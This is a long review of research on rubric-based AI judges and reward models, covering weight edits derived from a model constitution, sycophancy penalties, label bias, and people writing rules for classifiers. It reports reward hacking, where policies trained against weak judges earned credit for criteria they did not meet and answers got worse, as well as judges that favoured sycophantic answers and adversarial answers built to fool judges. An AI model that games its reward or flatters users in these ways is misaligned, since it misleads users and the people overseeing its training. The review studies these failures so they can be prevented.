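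People differ in the same way. When Pan and colleagues used a strict rule to combine one person's own scores for each criterion, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 0.6% of comparisons. When they applied the rule to the average of other people's scores for the same answers, the result contradicted the person's choice in 28.8%. Ranking the criteria more carefully would not remove this disagreement, because it comes from how people score each criterion.

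Definitions address that problem more directly, but it matters who writes them. *SoK* reports that letting language models elaborate on human rubrics lowered agreement. A model asked to clarify "respectful" can only give its own reading, so the rule's writer has to say whether blunt criticism counts as respectful.

Examples can mark the boundary of a rule where its definition is vague. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tested examples together with other repairs at Amazon. In the paper's illustration, a judge told to reward helpful, factual and clear answers gives a high score to a fluent reply that states a 60-day return period when the shop's policy allows 30 days. The system collects such mistakes and uses a language model to rewrite the rule. The rewrite can limit when the rule applies, name things not to reward, add examples of answers that wrongly passed, or state that strength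 in one respect cannot make up for failure in another.

The system accepts a rewrite only if it makes the judge harder to fool without greatly reducing agreement between judges. To test how easily the judge is fooled, another model writes answers designed to score well while violating the rule's purpose. The share of these answers that fooled the judge fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. Agreement between judges hardly changed, with Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement) falling from 0.531 to 0.519. Roy and colleagues applied all the repairs together, so it is unclear how much the examples contributed.

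## Does training on edited rules change a model as intended?

An edited rule can change a judge's verdicts as intended and still have the wrong effect on a model trained with that judge. For example, the rubric that ARGO extracted for ordinary ChatGPT users gives credit for concrete deliverables even when they contain minor inaccuracies. A developer could delete that allowance and train a model against a judge that uses the shortened rubric. The model might become more accurate, but it might also become vaguer, since vague answers contain fewer errors. Sodhi and colleagues, who published ARGO in March 2026, left the question open and called for experiments that edit a rubric, train a model against the edited version, and check both the targeted behaviour and any new faults.

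Six months later, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) ran much of that experiment in *From Constitutions to Control*. They took their rules from a constitution rather than a trained reward model, and edited the rules' weights rather than their wording.

### From a constitution to adjustable weights

The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into rubric items. Each item has a definition, a scale, a source passage and notes for the grader. One item scores how far a clever argument moves an answer towards breaking an absolute prohibition, from 0 for no wavering to 2 for treating the argument as potentially decisive. After several rounds of revision, there were 329 items, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful.

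Every revision aimed at four requirements, which are really conditions for safe editing:

- **Coverage.** The rubric should include most behaviours that matter, because a change to one weight may otherwise shift behaviours that no item measures.
- **Coherence.** Each item should measure one thing. Liberal and conservative argument have separate items, since a single "balance" item could not distinguish an answer that argues both sides from one that argues neither.
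- **Monotonicity.** A higher score should always mean more of the behaviour. Feedback can be too harsh or too soft, so those are two items.
- **Judgeability.** A grader should be able to score the item from the available information. The team dropped deliberate underperformance, which nobody can establish from a single answer.

Many of the 329 behaviours hardly ever appeared in the experiments. The team kept the 89 whose scores varied enough between answers or that it planned to adjust.

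Three models took part: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. For each of 800 prompts, a model scored a small pool of candidate answers on the 89 items. It then read the whole constitution and ranked the same candidates by repeatedly picking the best one left. Gaebler and colleagues fitted one weight $\beta_k$ per item so that the weighted scores would predict these rankings:

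$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{89}\beta_k\,\phi_k(x,y), \qquad P(y\text{ is picked first})=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}}$$

Here $\phi_k(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on item $k$. This model is called Bradley–Terry for two candidates and Plackett–Luce for longer rankings.

To make an edit, the researchers changed one or a few weights and recalculated the totals for a separate set of prompts, without regrading any answers. They then fine-tuned the model to imitate the highest-scoring candidate answer for each prompt. In an invented example, a user likes a poem, and there are two candidate pieces of feedback. The weight on specific comments stays at 0.5, and only the weight on sycophancy changes.

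| Candidate | Specific comments | Sycophancy | Total at +0.3 | Total at 0 | Total at −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates the poem 5 out of 5 | 1 | 3 | **1.4** | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Rates the poem 3 out of 5 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | **1.0** | **1.0** |

Deleting the item, which is the same as setting its weight to zero, changes the winner here. It would not if the flattering answer also scored high on another item, such as warmth.

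### Changing one weight at a time

Gaebler and colleagues made three kinds of edit and measured the size of each in standard deviations of the original reward, so a setting of 1 is a substantial change. At an infinite setting, the edited items decide the winner and everything else only breaks ties.

| Edit | Settings | Test | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward conservative argument and penalise liberal argument equally | −3, −1, 0, 1, 3, ±∞ | Questions on 25 US political topics, 7 of them absent from training | Lean from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative) |
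| Reward four kinds of helpfulness | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, ∞ | Requests for which the more helpful answer is less safe | Help from 0 to 3, harm from 1 to 5 |
| Penalise sycophancy and its opposite | 0, 0.5, 1, 2, ∞ | Feedback on poems and mathematical solutions, with arguments absent from training | Gap between ratings when the user likes and dislikes the same text |

GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model that had no part in the training, judged political lean, help and harm.

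The political edit moved all three models in the intended direction, including on the seven unseen topics, among them abortion, guns and climate. The fine-tuned models covered a range of political lean comparable to that of various existing models asked the same questions, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range.

The second edit made all three models more helpful and also more harmful, again including on types of request absent from training. The increase in harm is less disappointing because the researchers deliberately chose requests where being helpful conflicts with avoiding harm, and their measure of helpfulness gives full marks for usable assistance with a harmful request. The edit lets a developer choose a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without collecting new labels, but it does not improve the trade-off between them. The test also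 does not show how the edit affects responses to ordinary requests.

To look for side effects, the researchers varied the first two edits together. Changing the political weights had little effect on harm. Rewarding helpfulness made some models more liberal, and this was clearest in Gemma when it also had a strong conservative weighting. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and IFEval, an instruction-following test, stayed broadly stable across settings, although Qwen and GPT-OSS followed instructions somewhat less well than before any fine-tuning. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between neighbouring settings mean little.

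### A weight that rewarded sycophancy

Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, and Gemma was given the full text when it ranked the candidates. Yet the weight on sycophancy that best fitted Gemma's rankings was positive, so a more sycophantic answer earned a higher reward, other things being equal. The weight was close to zero for Qwen's rankings and negative for GPT-OSS's.

The item behind this weight measures how far an answer's judgement shifts towards what the user wants to hear. The grader removes the signs of what the user wants from the original prompt, gets a fresh answer to this neutral version, and compares the two answers. It scores the shift from 0 (no real change) to 4 (a wholesale change). Praise alone does not raise the score, because a good poem may deserve it. A second item, "performative independence", scores shifts in the opposite direction.

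Gemma may have preferred agreeable answers despite its instructions, much as other AI judges kept their own preferences when given contrary rules. Alternatively, the weight could be a proxy for some attractive quality that none of the other 88 items measures. Either way, a developer has reason to correct the weight, because training on these totals would favour the more sycophantic candidate. A neural reward model fitted to the same rankings could have learned the same preference without making it visible.

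The correction worked. As the penalty rose, all three models' ratings of a text depended less on whether the user liked or disliked it. The improvement extended to arguments, which the training had not included, and at the stronger settings the user's opinion affected ratings less than it did in the existing models. Penalising both items was a sensible precaution, because a penalty on agreement alone could reward a model for contradicting people.

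Part of the gap remained even under an infinite penalty. Gaebler and colleagues attribute some of this to grading errors, since a sycophantic answer that wrongly receives a low sycophancy score can still win. They suggest averaging several gradings of each answer.

These edits penalised an unwanted behaviour instead of just no longer rewarding it, so they do not quite test the effect of deleting a criterion. A second version of the reward comes closer. It lets the rankings set the size of each weight but not its sign, so desirable behaviours cannot have negative weights and undesirable ones cannot have positive weights. For Gemma, this rule would probably set the weight on sycophancy to zero. The steering experiments gave similar results with this version, which also corrects every weight with the wrong sign at once, including ones that nobody has noticed.

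### Biases that a rubric cannot express

A rubric can also block a bias by having no item for that bias. Gaebler and colleagues tested this by having models recommend one of two jobs to a person whose name and pronouns suggested a gender. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. Whenever the preferred answer went against the gender stereotype, the researchers corrupted the label by reversing it with probability $q$. They raised $q$ in steps from 0 to 1, and at $q=1$ every label favoured the stereotype.

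They fitted the rubric's weights to the corrupted labels, fine-tuned five neural reward models on the same labels, and used each reward to choose answers for training. Models trained with the neural rewards made more stereotyped recommendations as $q$ rose, even for films, although the corrupted labels concerned only jobs. Models trained with the rubric changed little. One rubric item measures whether an answer depends on a person's gender, but none records which gender benefits, so the weights could not directly favour stereotyped answers.

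The comparison somewhat favours the rubric. Its weights came from the corrupted job labels and uncorrupted rankings from the other three experiments, whereas the neural models' final training used only corrupted job labels. Some of the rubric's stability may therefore come from the clean data.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, isolate the mechanism better. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and created biased labels by adding about $b$ points to every man's score and subtracting about $b$ from every woman's. They then trained models to predict the biased scores and measured how much a prediction changed when the same application appeared to come from a man instead of a woman. If a model predicts the biased scores perfectly from the information it has, this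 bias equals

$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_0 + 2b\,\big(\pi_m - \pi_f\big)$$

where $\text{bias}_0$ is the bias of a model trained on the original scores. The term $\pi_m$ is the average probability of being male that the information implies for the male version of an application, and $\pi_f$ is the same probability for the female version. The labels can therefore pass on their bias only as far as the information reveals gender.

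With ordinary text embeddings, the difference $\pi_m-\pi_f$ was 0.91, so an advantage of 2.5 points adds $2 \times 2.5 \times 0.91 \approx 4.6$ points of bias. Hardly any women would then have been in the top 20% of applicants. In the alternative, GPT-5 models scored each application on 396 criteria developed with the admissions staff. These scores contained little information about gender, and the bias stayed close to zero at every value of $b$.

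| Information given to the model | How well it predicts gender (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Text embeddings | 99.6% |
| Text embeddings after removing names, pronouns and similar cues | 81.3% |
| Scores on 396 criteria | 61.7% |

The criteria predicted the biased scores worse than the embeddings did, but predicted the original scores better. When labels are wrong, a rubric that agrees with them less can therefore be better, which complicates ranking rubrics by agreement alone.

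This protection doesn't cover biases about things the rubric records. When Isley and colleagues instead biased the labels towards applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, the models still treated the male and female versions of an application alike. But they learned to reward those subjects because the rubric records what people studied, and the quality of the admitted class fell. A rubric with an item for confidence could similarly pick up an annotator's bias towards confident answers.

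### Editing the labels instead

A developer who finds an unwanted preference can also correct the data that the reward comes from instead of changing the reward itself. Movva and colleagues used WIMHF's feature for refusals to reverse 1,000 labels in LMArena. The reward model's safety score rose by 37 points, while its scores for other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error.

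This is a large gain for an edit that took little work, though the corrected reward model still chose the right answer in fewer than half of the safety cases. The experiment tested the reward model on a fixed set of answers and did not use it to train a language model. It therefore cannot show whether a language model trained this way would become safer or would start refusing harmless requests, as Mu and colleagues' first model did.

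The same reversals change LMArena's public rankings. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the corrected labels, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. More than half of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

WIMHF's weights can also differ from person to person. For each feature $j$, Movva and colleagues estimated a separate weight for each annotator $a$, on the assumption that these weights vary around a shared average:

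$$\beta_{j,a}\sim\mathcal N(\beta_j,\tau_j^2)$$

A large $\tau_j$ means people disagree about the feature. In Community Alignment, the most divisive feature was using prose instead of lists, with $\tau=0.42$, while the next largest value was 0.22. Most annotators disliked prose, but an estimated 18% preferred it.

The researchers then adjusted this one weight for each person and left all the others at their shared values. Learning from up to 16 of a person's conversations raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by 1.1%. Choosing conversations whose two answers differed most in format produced gains from fewer examples. The improvement is small, and a neural network that adapted to everything about a person might achieve more. But adjusting only this weight lets a developer give people the format they like without also giving them answers that match their politics.

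### When the model writes its own answers

Gaebler and colleagues trained their models only on existing answers, nine for each political question and four for each harmful request, so a bad edit could at worst select the wrong answer. In full reinforcement learning, which Gunjal and colleagues use with rubrics, the model keeps writing new answers, and training also reinforces those that the judge mistakenly scores well.

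The medical training in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran for 300 steps, each with 64 prompts and 8 answers per prompt, for a total of about 154,000 answers. As a rough estimate, suppose the judge at first wrongly gives top marks to one answer in 1,000. About 150 such answers would appear even if training had no effect on how often they occur, but each one makes the next more likely. At the same error rate, the 9,000 candidate answers to Gaebler and colleagues' 1,000 political training questions would include about nine, and training would not increase that number.

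*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how far this process goes. Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. In some runs the judge was GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. In others it was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel on 92% of each. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel models rejected.

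| Judge during training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the runs with the weaker judge, most of the apparent progress was false. The reward still kept rising, so it could not be used to decide when to stop training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model improved until step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

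The researchers sorted 53,447 of these mistakes into three about equally common types. In the first, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. In the second, it treated something the answer left unstated as stated. In the third, it accepted a related idea in place of the right one. The better judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions. A developer can make the first type less likely by splitting a rule that asks for two things into two rules.

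Even with better judging, training on the rubrics did not produce answers that judges preferred without them. The medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B won 85.8% of comparisons with the untrained model when a panel of three AI judges used the rubrics. Without a rubric, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. AI judges without rubrics are also biased, but usually towards longer answers, which would have helped the trained model here.

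A possible reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could be bloated, misleading or subtly false. Training raised the share of "contains" criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The evidence is correlational, and each condition had a single run.

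In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a medical model's scores rose on its rubric but fell on physicians' criteria. The paper attributes more of this mismatch to adding up separate scores. Its most useful experiment for anyone editing a rubric requires no training. The researchers made small changes to the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed.

| Change to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
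|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | about +1 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 |

An answer that drops its main advice and adds a few medical terms therefore scores higher. A developer can run the same check on an edited rubric before training a model on it.

Length alone does not explain the loss. Capping the answers made them 42% shorter, but the model still scored only 27.1 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 without the cap and 54.1 before training. Most of the fall came early. In one set of runs, the score dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. When the researchers instead fine-tuned the model on ready-made answers released with the same collection of rubrics, its score rose to 66.3. This is consistent with the idea that imitating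 existing answers is a less demanding test, so Gaebler and colleagues' results might not hold under full reinforcement learning.

The two explanations are compatible. Changing only how the criteria combine recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so faults that no criterion mentions could explain much of the rest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a repair that addresses both. It sorts the criteria into all-or-nothing groups that follow the phases of a consultation, and each group has a clause that cancels its credit if the answer has a serious fault, such as delaying urgent care. The repaired rubric raised both the physicians' score, to 36.8, and coverage of the ordinary criteria. The model still did worse on the physicians' criteria than it had before training, and its answers were about three times as long.

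Other remedies do not change how the criteria are combined. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each step, so that the model does not keep training against the same rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for exploitable defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) add known biases to a judge so they can see when a model begins to exploit each one.

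### Behaviour that no rule mentions

Even a successful edit can push a model towards a different fault. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with full reinforcement learning and a Skywork reward model, and subtracted a penalty for length:

$$\tilde R = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

The length penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, which at $\lambda=8$ reduced the penalty by about 2.7 points. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither had changed in runs without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. A likely reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words and reward models tend to score confident answers well, so the model could shorten its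 answers by dropping caveats and lose little reward.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*, and they prove that the usual tests, which score a fixed set of answers, cannot detect it. In their example, a developer applies the same edit to the same reward for four different starting models, and the results on the fixed answers are identical. After training, one model has improved, one has improved but gained a new bias, one has swapped its old bias for a new one, and one has overcorrected and become worse. The developer can tell the four cases apart only from the trained models' own answers. None of the 30 published corrections that the team reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. The safety gain from WIMHF's reversed labels was also measured on a fixed test, so it doesn't show this either.

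Gaebler and colleagues examined their trained models' own answers, and the coverage requirement is partly a defence against this problem. For example, an item for overstating certainty can lower the reward when a model drops caveats. But an item protects a behaviour only while it contributes to the reward, and the experiments used 89 of the 329 items. The other 240 were excluded mostly because the existing candidate answers rarely differed on them. A model trained to increase the reward might still change those behaviours when it writes its own answers.

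The choice of checks also matters. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy of what the trained model writes, and repeating the experiment from at least two starting models. Gaebler and colleagues used MMLU to check that their edits had not damaged the models' knowledge. In the length experiment, MMLU scores stayed the same while accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 15 points.

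## Can people without technical training understand and revise the rules?

AI researchers did the editing in these experiments. One of the main arguments for written rules is that a teacher, a dietitian or an ordinary user could also edit them, because they are in everyday language. Editing rules would take four abilities. Almost anyone can *read* the rule "prefer answers that do not mention sustainability". *Predicting* what the rule will do is harder, because the reader has to think of cases such as a good answer about recycling that it would reject. *Writing* a rule means putting a preference into words, and *repairing* one means working out why a judge gave a wrong verdict and changing the wording without making other verdicts wrong.

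In most studies of writing and repairing rules, the participants were software developers or other professionals who already worked with language models. The best evidence about people with no programming experience comes from a study of filters for online comments, not AI answers.

### Predicting a judge's verdicts

Gajcin and colleagues directly tested how well people could predict a guard model's verdicts after reading rules from GloVE, the method that turns those verdicts into IF-DESPITE rules. They recruited 18 people within IBM and had one group read GloVE's rules about concepts and the other read GELPE's rules about individual words. Everyone then predicted whether the guard would call each of ten prompts harmful. The prompts came from XSTest, which tests whether models are too cautious.

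The group with GloVE's rules was right 60% of the time and the group with GELPE's rules 58%, a difference that was not significant. If the groups were equal in size, each made 90 predictions, so the margin of error on the two-point gap is at least 14 points. GloVE's rules could therefore be considerably better or worse than GELPE's for this purpose. Both groups had rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped people predict better than they would have with common sense alone.

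Participants gave GloVE's rules higher ratings on every measure of satisfaction, but only the difference in perceived usefulness was significant (p = 0.04). Comparing five unrelated ratings would produce at least one result this strong about a fifth of the time, even if there were no real difference. The ratings are also weak evidence of understanding, since the group that found its rules more useful predicted hardly any better.

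Gajcin and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to comprehend the rules, but incomplete rules would produce the same low scores. In the main experiment, GloVE's rules matched Granite Guardian on 74% of XSTest texts and Llama Guard on only 60%, so someone who applied the Llama Guard rules perfectly would predict its verdicts correctly about 60% of the time. A better test would ask people both what the rules imply for each prompt and what the guard will do. People who understood the rules would get the first question right, even if the rules were too incomplete to predict the guard's verdicts.

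### Writing a first set of rules

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) recruited 37 people with no programming experience, most of them undergraduates at two US universities. Participants imagined that they had posted popular videos about gun control and wanted to filter the comments. Each person first marked 100 real YouTube comments "keep" or "remove" so that the researchers could test the filters against that person's preferences. Participants then built three filters in random order, with 15 minutes for each.

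| Method | What the person does | Easiest for | Comments reviewed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Marks more comments "keep" or "remove", and a small model learns from them | Preferences that people feel but cannot define | 133 |
| Keyword rules | Lists words and combinations of words to look for | A particular topic or event | 127 |
| Prompts | Describes unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they like | General preferences that people can state clearly | 53 |

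The prompts are the closest of the three to a constitution, because a language model (GPT-4) interprets the description to decide which comments fit it. The keyword rules are more like GELPE's, since a program only checks whether certain words are present.

Prompts removed more of the comments that participants wanted to remove. Their *recall*, the share of these unwanted comments that the filter removed, was 0.23 higher than for keyword rules and 0.21 higher than for labelling. *Precision*, the share of removed comments that were unwanted, was about the same for prompts and keyword rules. The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.11 higher for prompts than for keyword rules. Accuracy over all 100 comments was the same for all three methods.

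Prompts may have made the filters broader, which would explain these results. The average participant wanted to remove 35 of the 100 comments, so a recall gain of 0.23 means that the filter caught about eight more of them. Since accuracy did not change, it must also have removed about eight more comments that the participant wanted to keep. Some people would welcome this change, such as the participant who said that seeing unwanted content was far worse than missing a harmless post. Another participant wanted to avoid an echo chamber and preferred to see some infuriating comments.

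Prompts have a clearer advantage in speed. With prompts, participants reached 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average. They also had to read fewer than half as many comments as with the other methods, which matters when the comments are upsetting.

The interviews help explain why each method suited a different kind of preference. Someone who wants to remove violent threats in general can say so in a prompt, but would struggle to list every word a threat might contain. One participant pointed out that 1,000 unwanted words would need 1,000 entries in a keyword filter, whereas a language model could infer the rest from ten. Keyword rules were better for hiding news about one distressing event, such as a bombing, because a prompt might also remove comments about similar events. Participants who knew what they disliked only when they saw it preferred to label comments and let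 the model find the pattern. They also found labelling less frustrating and less mentally demanding than the other two methods.

Participants did not rank any of the three methods significantly higher than the others for use in real life, even though writing prompts led to better test scores. The participants were young and educated, and the comments were all in English and about one political topic, so other groups might find writing prompts harder or easier.

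### Repairing a rule that goes wrong

After the first few minutes, participants could no longer improve their prompts much. Recall levelled off in the last five minutes, while precision rose slightly at the start, fell a little and then stayed flat. Participants usually responded to mistakes by adding another category of unwanted comment, which can raise recall but doesn't stop the filter from removing too much. Narrowing an existing description would have helped with that, but many found it too mentally demanding.

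Participants often knew which description was at fault, because the system applied each one separately and showed which had removed a comment. This helped them find a problem but not always fix it. One participant had written something about harmful descriptions and could not understand why the filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best". Another pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, but the filter still let that comment through.

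Many of the other difficulties were about degree. Participants wanted to separate mild insults, such as calling someone a fool, from serious personal attacks, or real threats from harmless uses of "shoot" and "kill". GPT-4 tended to interpret their descriptions broadly, and one participant suspected that its threshold for "extreme" differed from their own. Jones and colleagues found similar mismatches in the meanings of words such as "enthusiastic", but they could look inside the model to find them, whereas an ordinary user has to infer them from a handful of mistakes.

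Many participants then made their prompts more like the other two methods. Some replaced a general description with a list of insults, hoping the model would catch variant spellings without generalising any further. Others added examples of comments to keep or remove, and four people included more than five examples. The examples helped participants express distinctions they could not put into words, although one participant thought the model became confused when many examples were alike.

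Wang and colleagues used a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and had it judge ten comments at a time to keep waiting times short. A current model would probably make fewer baffling mistakes. But it would still have to infer how a particular person distinguishes an insult from an attack, and that person would still have to notice and describe any wrong inference.

Participants understood their keyword filters' mistakes better than those of filters built from prompts or labelled examples, and prompts were only slightly better than labelling in this respect. So a plain English description can be easy to read and still leave its author unsure what a language model will do with it. A keyword list might still be the better choice for a community moderator who has to justify each decision, even if it catches fewer unwanted comments.

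### Criteria that change during grading

Repairing the rules is even harder when people's standards change as they work. People need criteria to grade answers, but they discover many of those criteria by grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024).

The tool EvalGen first has a language model suggest criteria for a task. The user can edit or delete these criteria and add new ones. The model then writes several checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions for an AI judge. While the checks run, the user marks answers "good" or "bad". For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the check that best matches those marks.

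Nine experienced developers tried the tool. They checked the work of a language model that picked out up to three well-known entities in a tweet, such as people or companies, and described each in a sentence. Five wanted to add new criteria when they saw unfamiliar kinds of bad answer, but the tool did not let them do so while grading. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, began by failing any answer that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to accept an answer if *most* of its entities were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

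Criteria drift makes agreement harder to interpret because some marks may follow a standard the user has since abandoned. One participant twice marked an answer "bad" only to stay consistent with earlier marks, although it no longer seemed bad. An automatic check that agreed with those marks would have reproduced a rule the participant no longer held. The same could happen with rules recovered from preference pairs if annotators' standards changed during labeling.

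Some of the disagreement came from wording that had seemed clear. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the answer should not mention Nike at all. Another was happy for the answer to mention Nike, as long as it left out the "#". EvalGen gave both a check that looked for the symbol, which suited only the second person. The nine participants rated how well the final checks matched their own marks, giving scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8.

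Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would solve the problem. They compare criteria to legal standards, which courts keep refining as new cases arrive. But their participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so the study can't show whether the criteria would have stopped changing after a few more hours. Every participant had built software with language models, so the study does show that technical training doesn't remove the difficulty.

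### Learning, or fitting the rules to a few answers?

When someone changes a criterion after reading AI answers, the change may be an improvement because they noticed something that matters, or it may fit those few answers and work badly on others. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) raises this question after a study of ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers), ten lay users who had received advice from a dietitian or help from a tutor, and five language models. Each wrote criteria for three requests in their field, first from the request alone and then after reading three AI answers to it.

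Seeing the answers changed what the experts wrote about. Before seeing any, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand. Afterwards, they wrote or revised an average of 4.2 such criteria each. Experts in both fields also started asking for headings and bullet points after seeing answers that had them. The experts may have noticed real needs they had overlooked, or they may have copied features of the answers they saw.

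One dietitian added a rule against the paleo diet and carb cycling after reading a weight-loss answer that recommended them. The correction was sensible, but a rule that names specific diets will not catch other bad ones. The language models' criteria were more obviously tied to the answers. After reading an answer to an algebra problem that said multiplying both sides by 4 was the next logical step, one model required responses to say the same. A judge using this criterion would penalise a response that took another valid step.

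Telling learning from overfitting requires testing the revised rules on answers that their author has not seen and comparing the judge's verdicts with the author's own. Szymanski and colleagues did not do this, but the experiment with comment filters provides some indirect evidence. Participants often chose a few comments that the filter had got wrong and adjusted the prompt until it got them right. Performance on a separate set of comments barely improved in the last ten minutes. Overfitting could explain this, although participants may also have run out of ideas or patience.

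Experts and lay users noticed different things. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user asked for every ingredient and all the nutritional facts. Lay users paid more attention to layout, plain language and whether the food was within their budget. Both groups wrote new criteria in response to gaps or mistakes in the answers. The language models did not, and their criteria mostly restated the request, for instance that the advice should be clear and suited to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's disease.

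A few criteria contradicted each other. One model's criterion required an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step so that the student could try it, but another model's criterion required all the remaining steps. The models' criteria favored more complete answers, but completeness is often the wrong standard for teaching.

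Szymanski and colleagues propose a staged process based on these differences. Experts write criteria before they see any answers, so that the answers don't narrow their thinking. Language models add basic checks that the answer follows the request, and help people turn vague preferences into specific statements. Lay users contribute later, while trying out the product. Experts then check for errors and omissions, if the budget allows.

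This seems to conflict with advice from the developers who used EvalGen. The two who graded answers before choosing criteria found it useful, and another said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. But the developers were working on an unfamiliar task with no professional standard, while the dietitians and teachers had years of knowledge. Experts could use that knowledge and still learn from examples if they recorded their criteria both before and after seeing answers. Anyone could then see which rules came from professional knowledge and which were reactions to particular answers. The staged process is untested. Szymanski and colleagues also did not check whether an AI judge is more reliable with the experts' criteria than with anyone else's.

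Some participants left a criterion vague on purpose, to mark a point that people needed to discuss. An interface that automatically made every rule precise would have hidden that choice.

### Turning reactions into rules

If people find it easier to react to an answer than to write a rule, software can try to write the rule from their reaction. *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023) describes such a tool, built at Google for people designing their own chatbots. Its rules are for a chatbot rather than a judge, but writing them poses the same problem.

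In the first part of the study, eight professionals wrote 79 rules without help. They said it was hard to work out what they disliked about a response and then to turn that reaction into an instruction. They also found it hard to imagine a better response when the chatbot's was acceptable. Many of their rules applied only in certain circumstances, such as a rule to recommend a different cuisine if the user mentioned what they ate last night. Inverse Constitutional AI has trouble recovering conditional rules like this.

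ConstitutionMaker shows three possible responses at each turn of the conversation. The user can praise, criticise or rewrite one, and can pick from ready-made reasons instead of typing. A language model turns this feedback into a rule and adds it to the chatbot's instructions, where the user can inspect and edit it. Inverse Constitutional AI similarly derives rules from a dataset, but in ConstitutionMaker the person who gave the feedback is present to correct the rule.

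Fourteen industry professionals, all familiar with prompting, tried both this tool and a simpler version that showed a single response and gave no help with writing rules. With the simpler version, they tended to write a rule only when the chatbot did something clearly wrong. They wrote more rules with the full version because they compared its three responses and praised their favourite. They felt that these rules guided the chatbot better and took less mental effort to write.

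The help also changed the kind of mistake participants made. Rules they wrote unaided were often too vague, while rules from the full tool were sometimes, though less often, too specific. Henneking and Beger found the same weakness in rules based on a single pair of answers, such as the one about a hot sauce. With either version, participants sometimes ended up with rules that contradicted each other, and turning reactions into rules one at a time does not settle which rule should take priority.

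In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied more closely how people revise rules for an AI judge. At IBM, 15 people with experience evaluating models wrote criteria for article summaries, the inclusiveness of an office party invitation, and the accuracy of answers from a human resources chatbot. They did each kind of task twice, once with the judge rating each text on a scale the participant had defined (direct assessment) and once with the judge comparing texts in pairs.

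Participants could run the judge, read its verdicts and explanations, and revise their criteria until they were satisfied. They ran it 131 times over 90 tasks. Based on the reported difference between the two versions, that is about 1.8 runs per task for direct assessment and 1.1 for comparing pairs, so participants rarely revised their criteria for pairs. They may have been satisfied sooner, or they may have had less to revise, since the form for pairs has only a short description and no scale. They also rated the judge's explanations 0.73 points less helpful for pairs, on a five-point scale.

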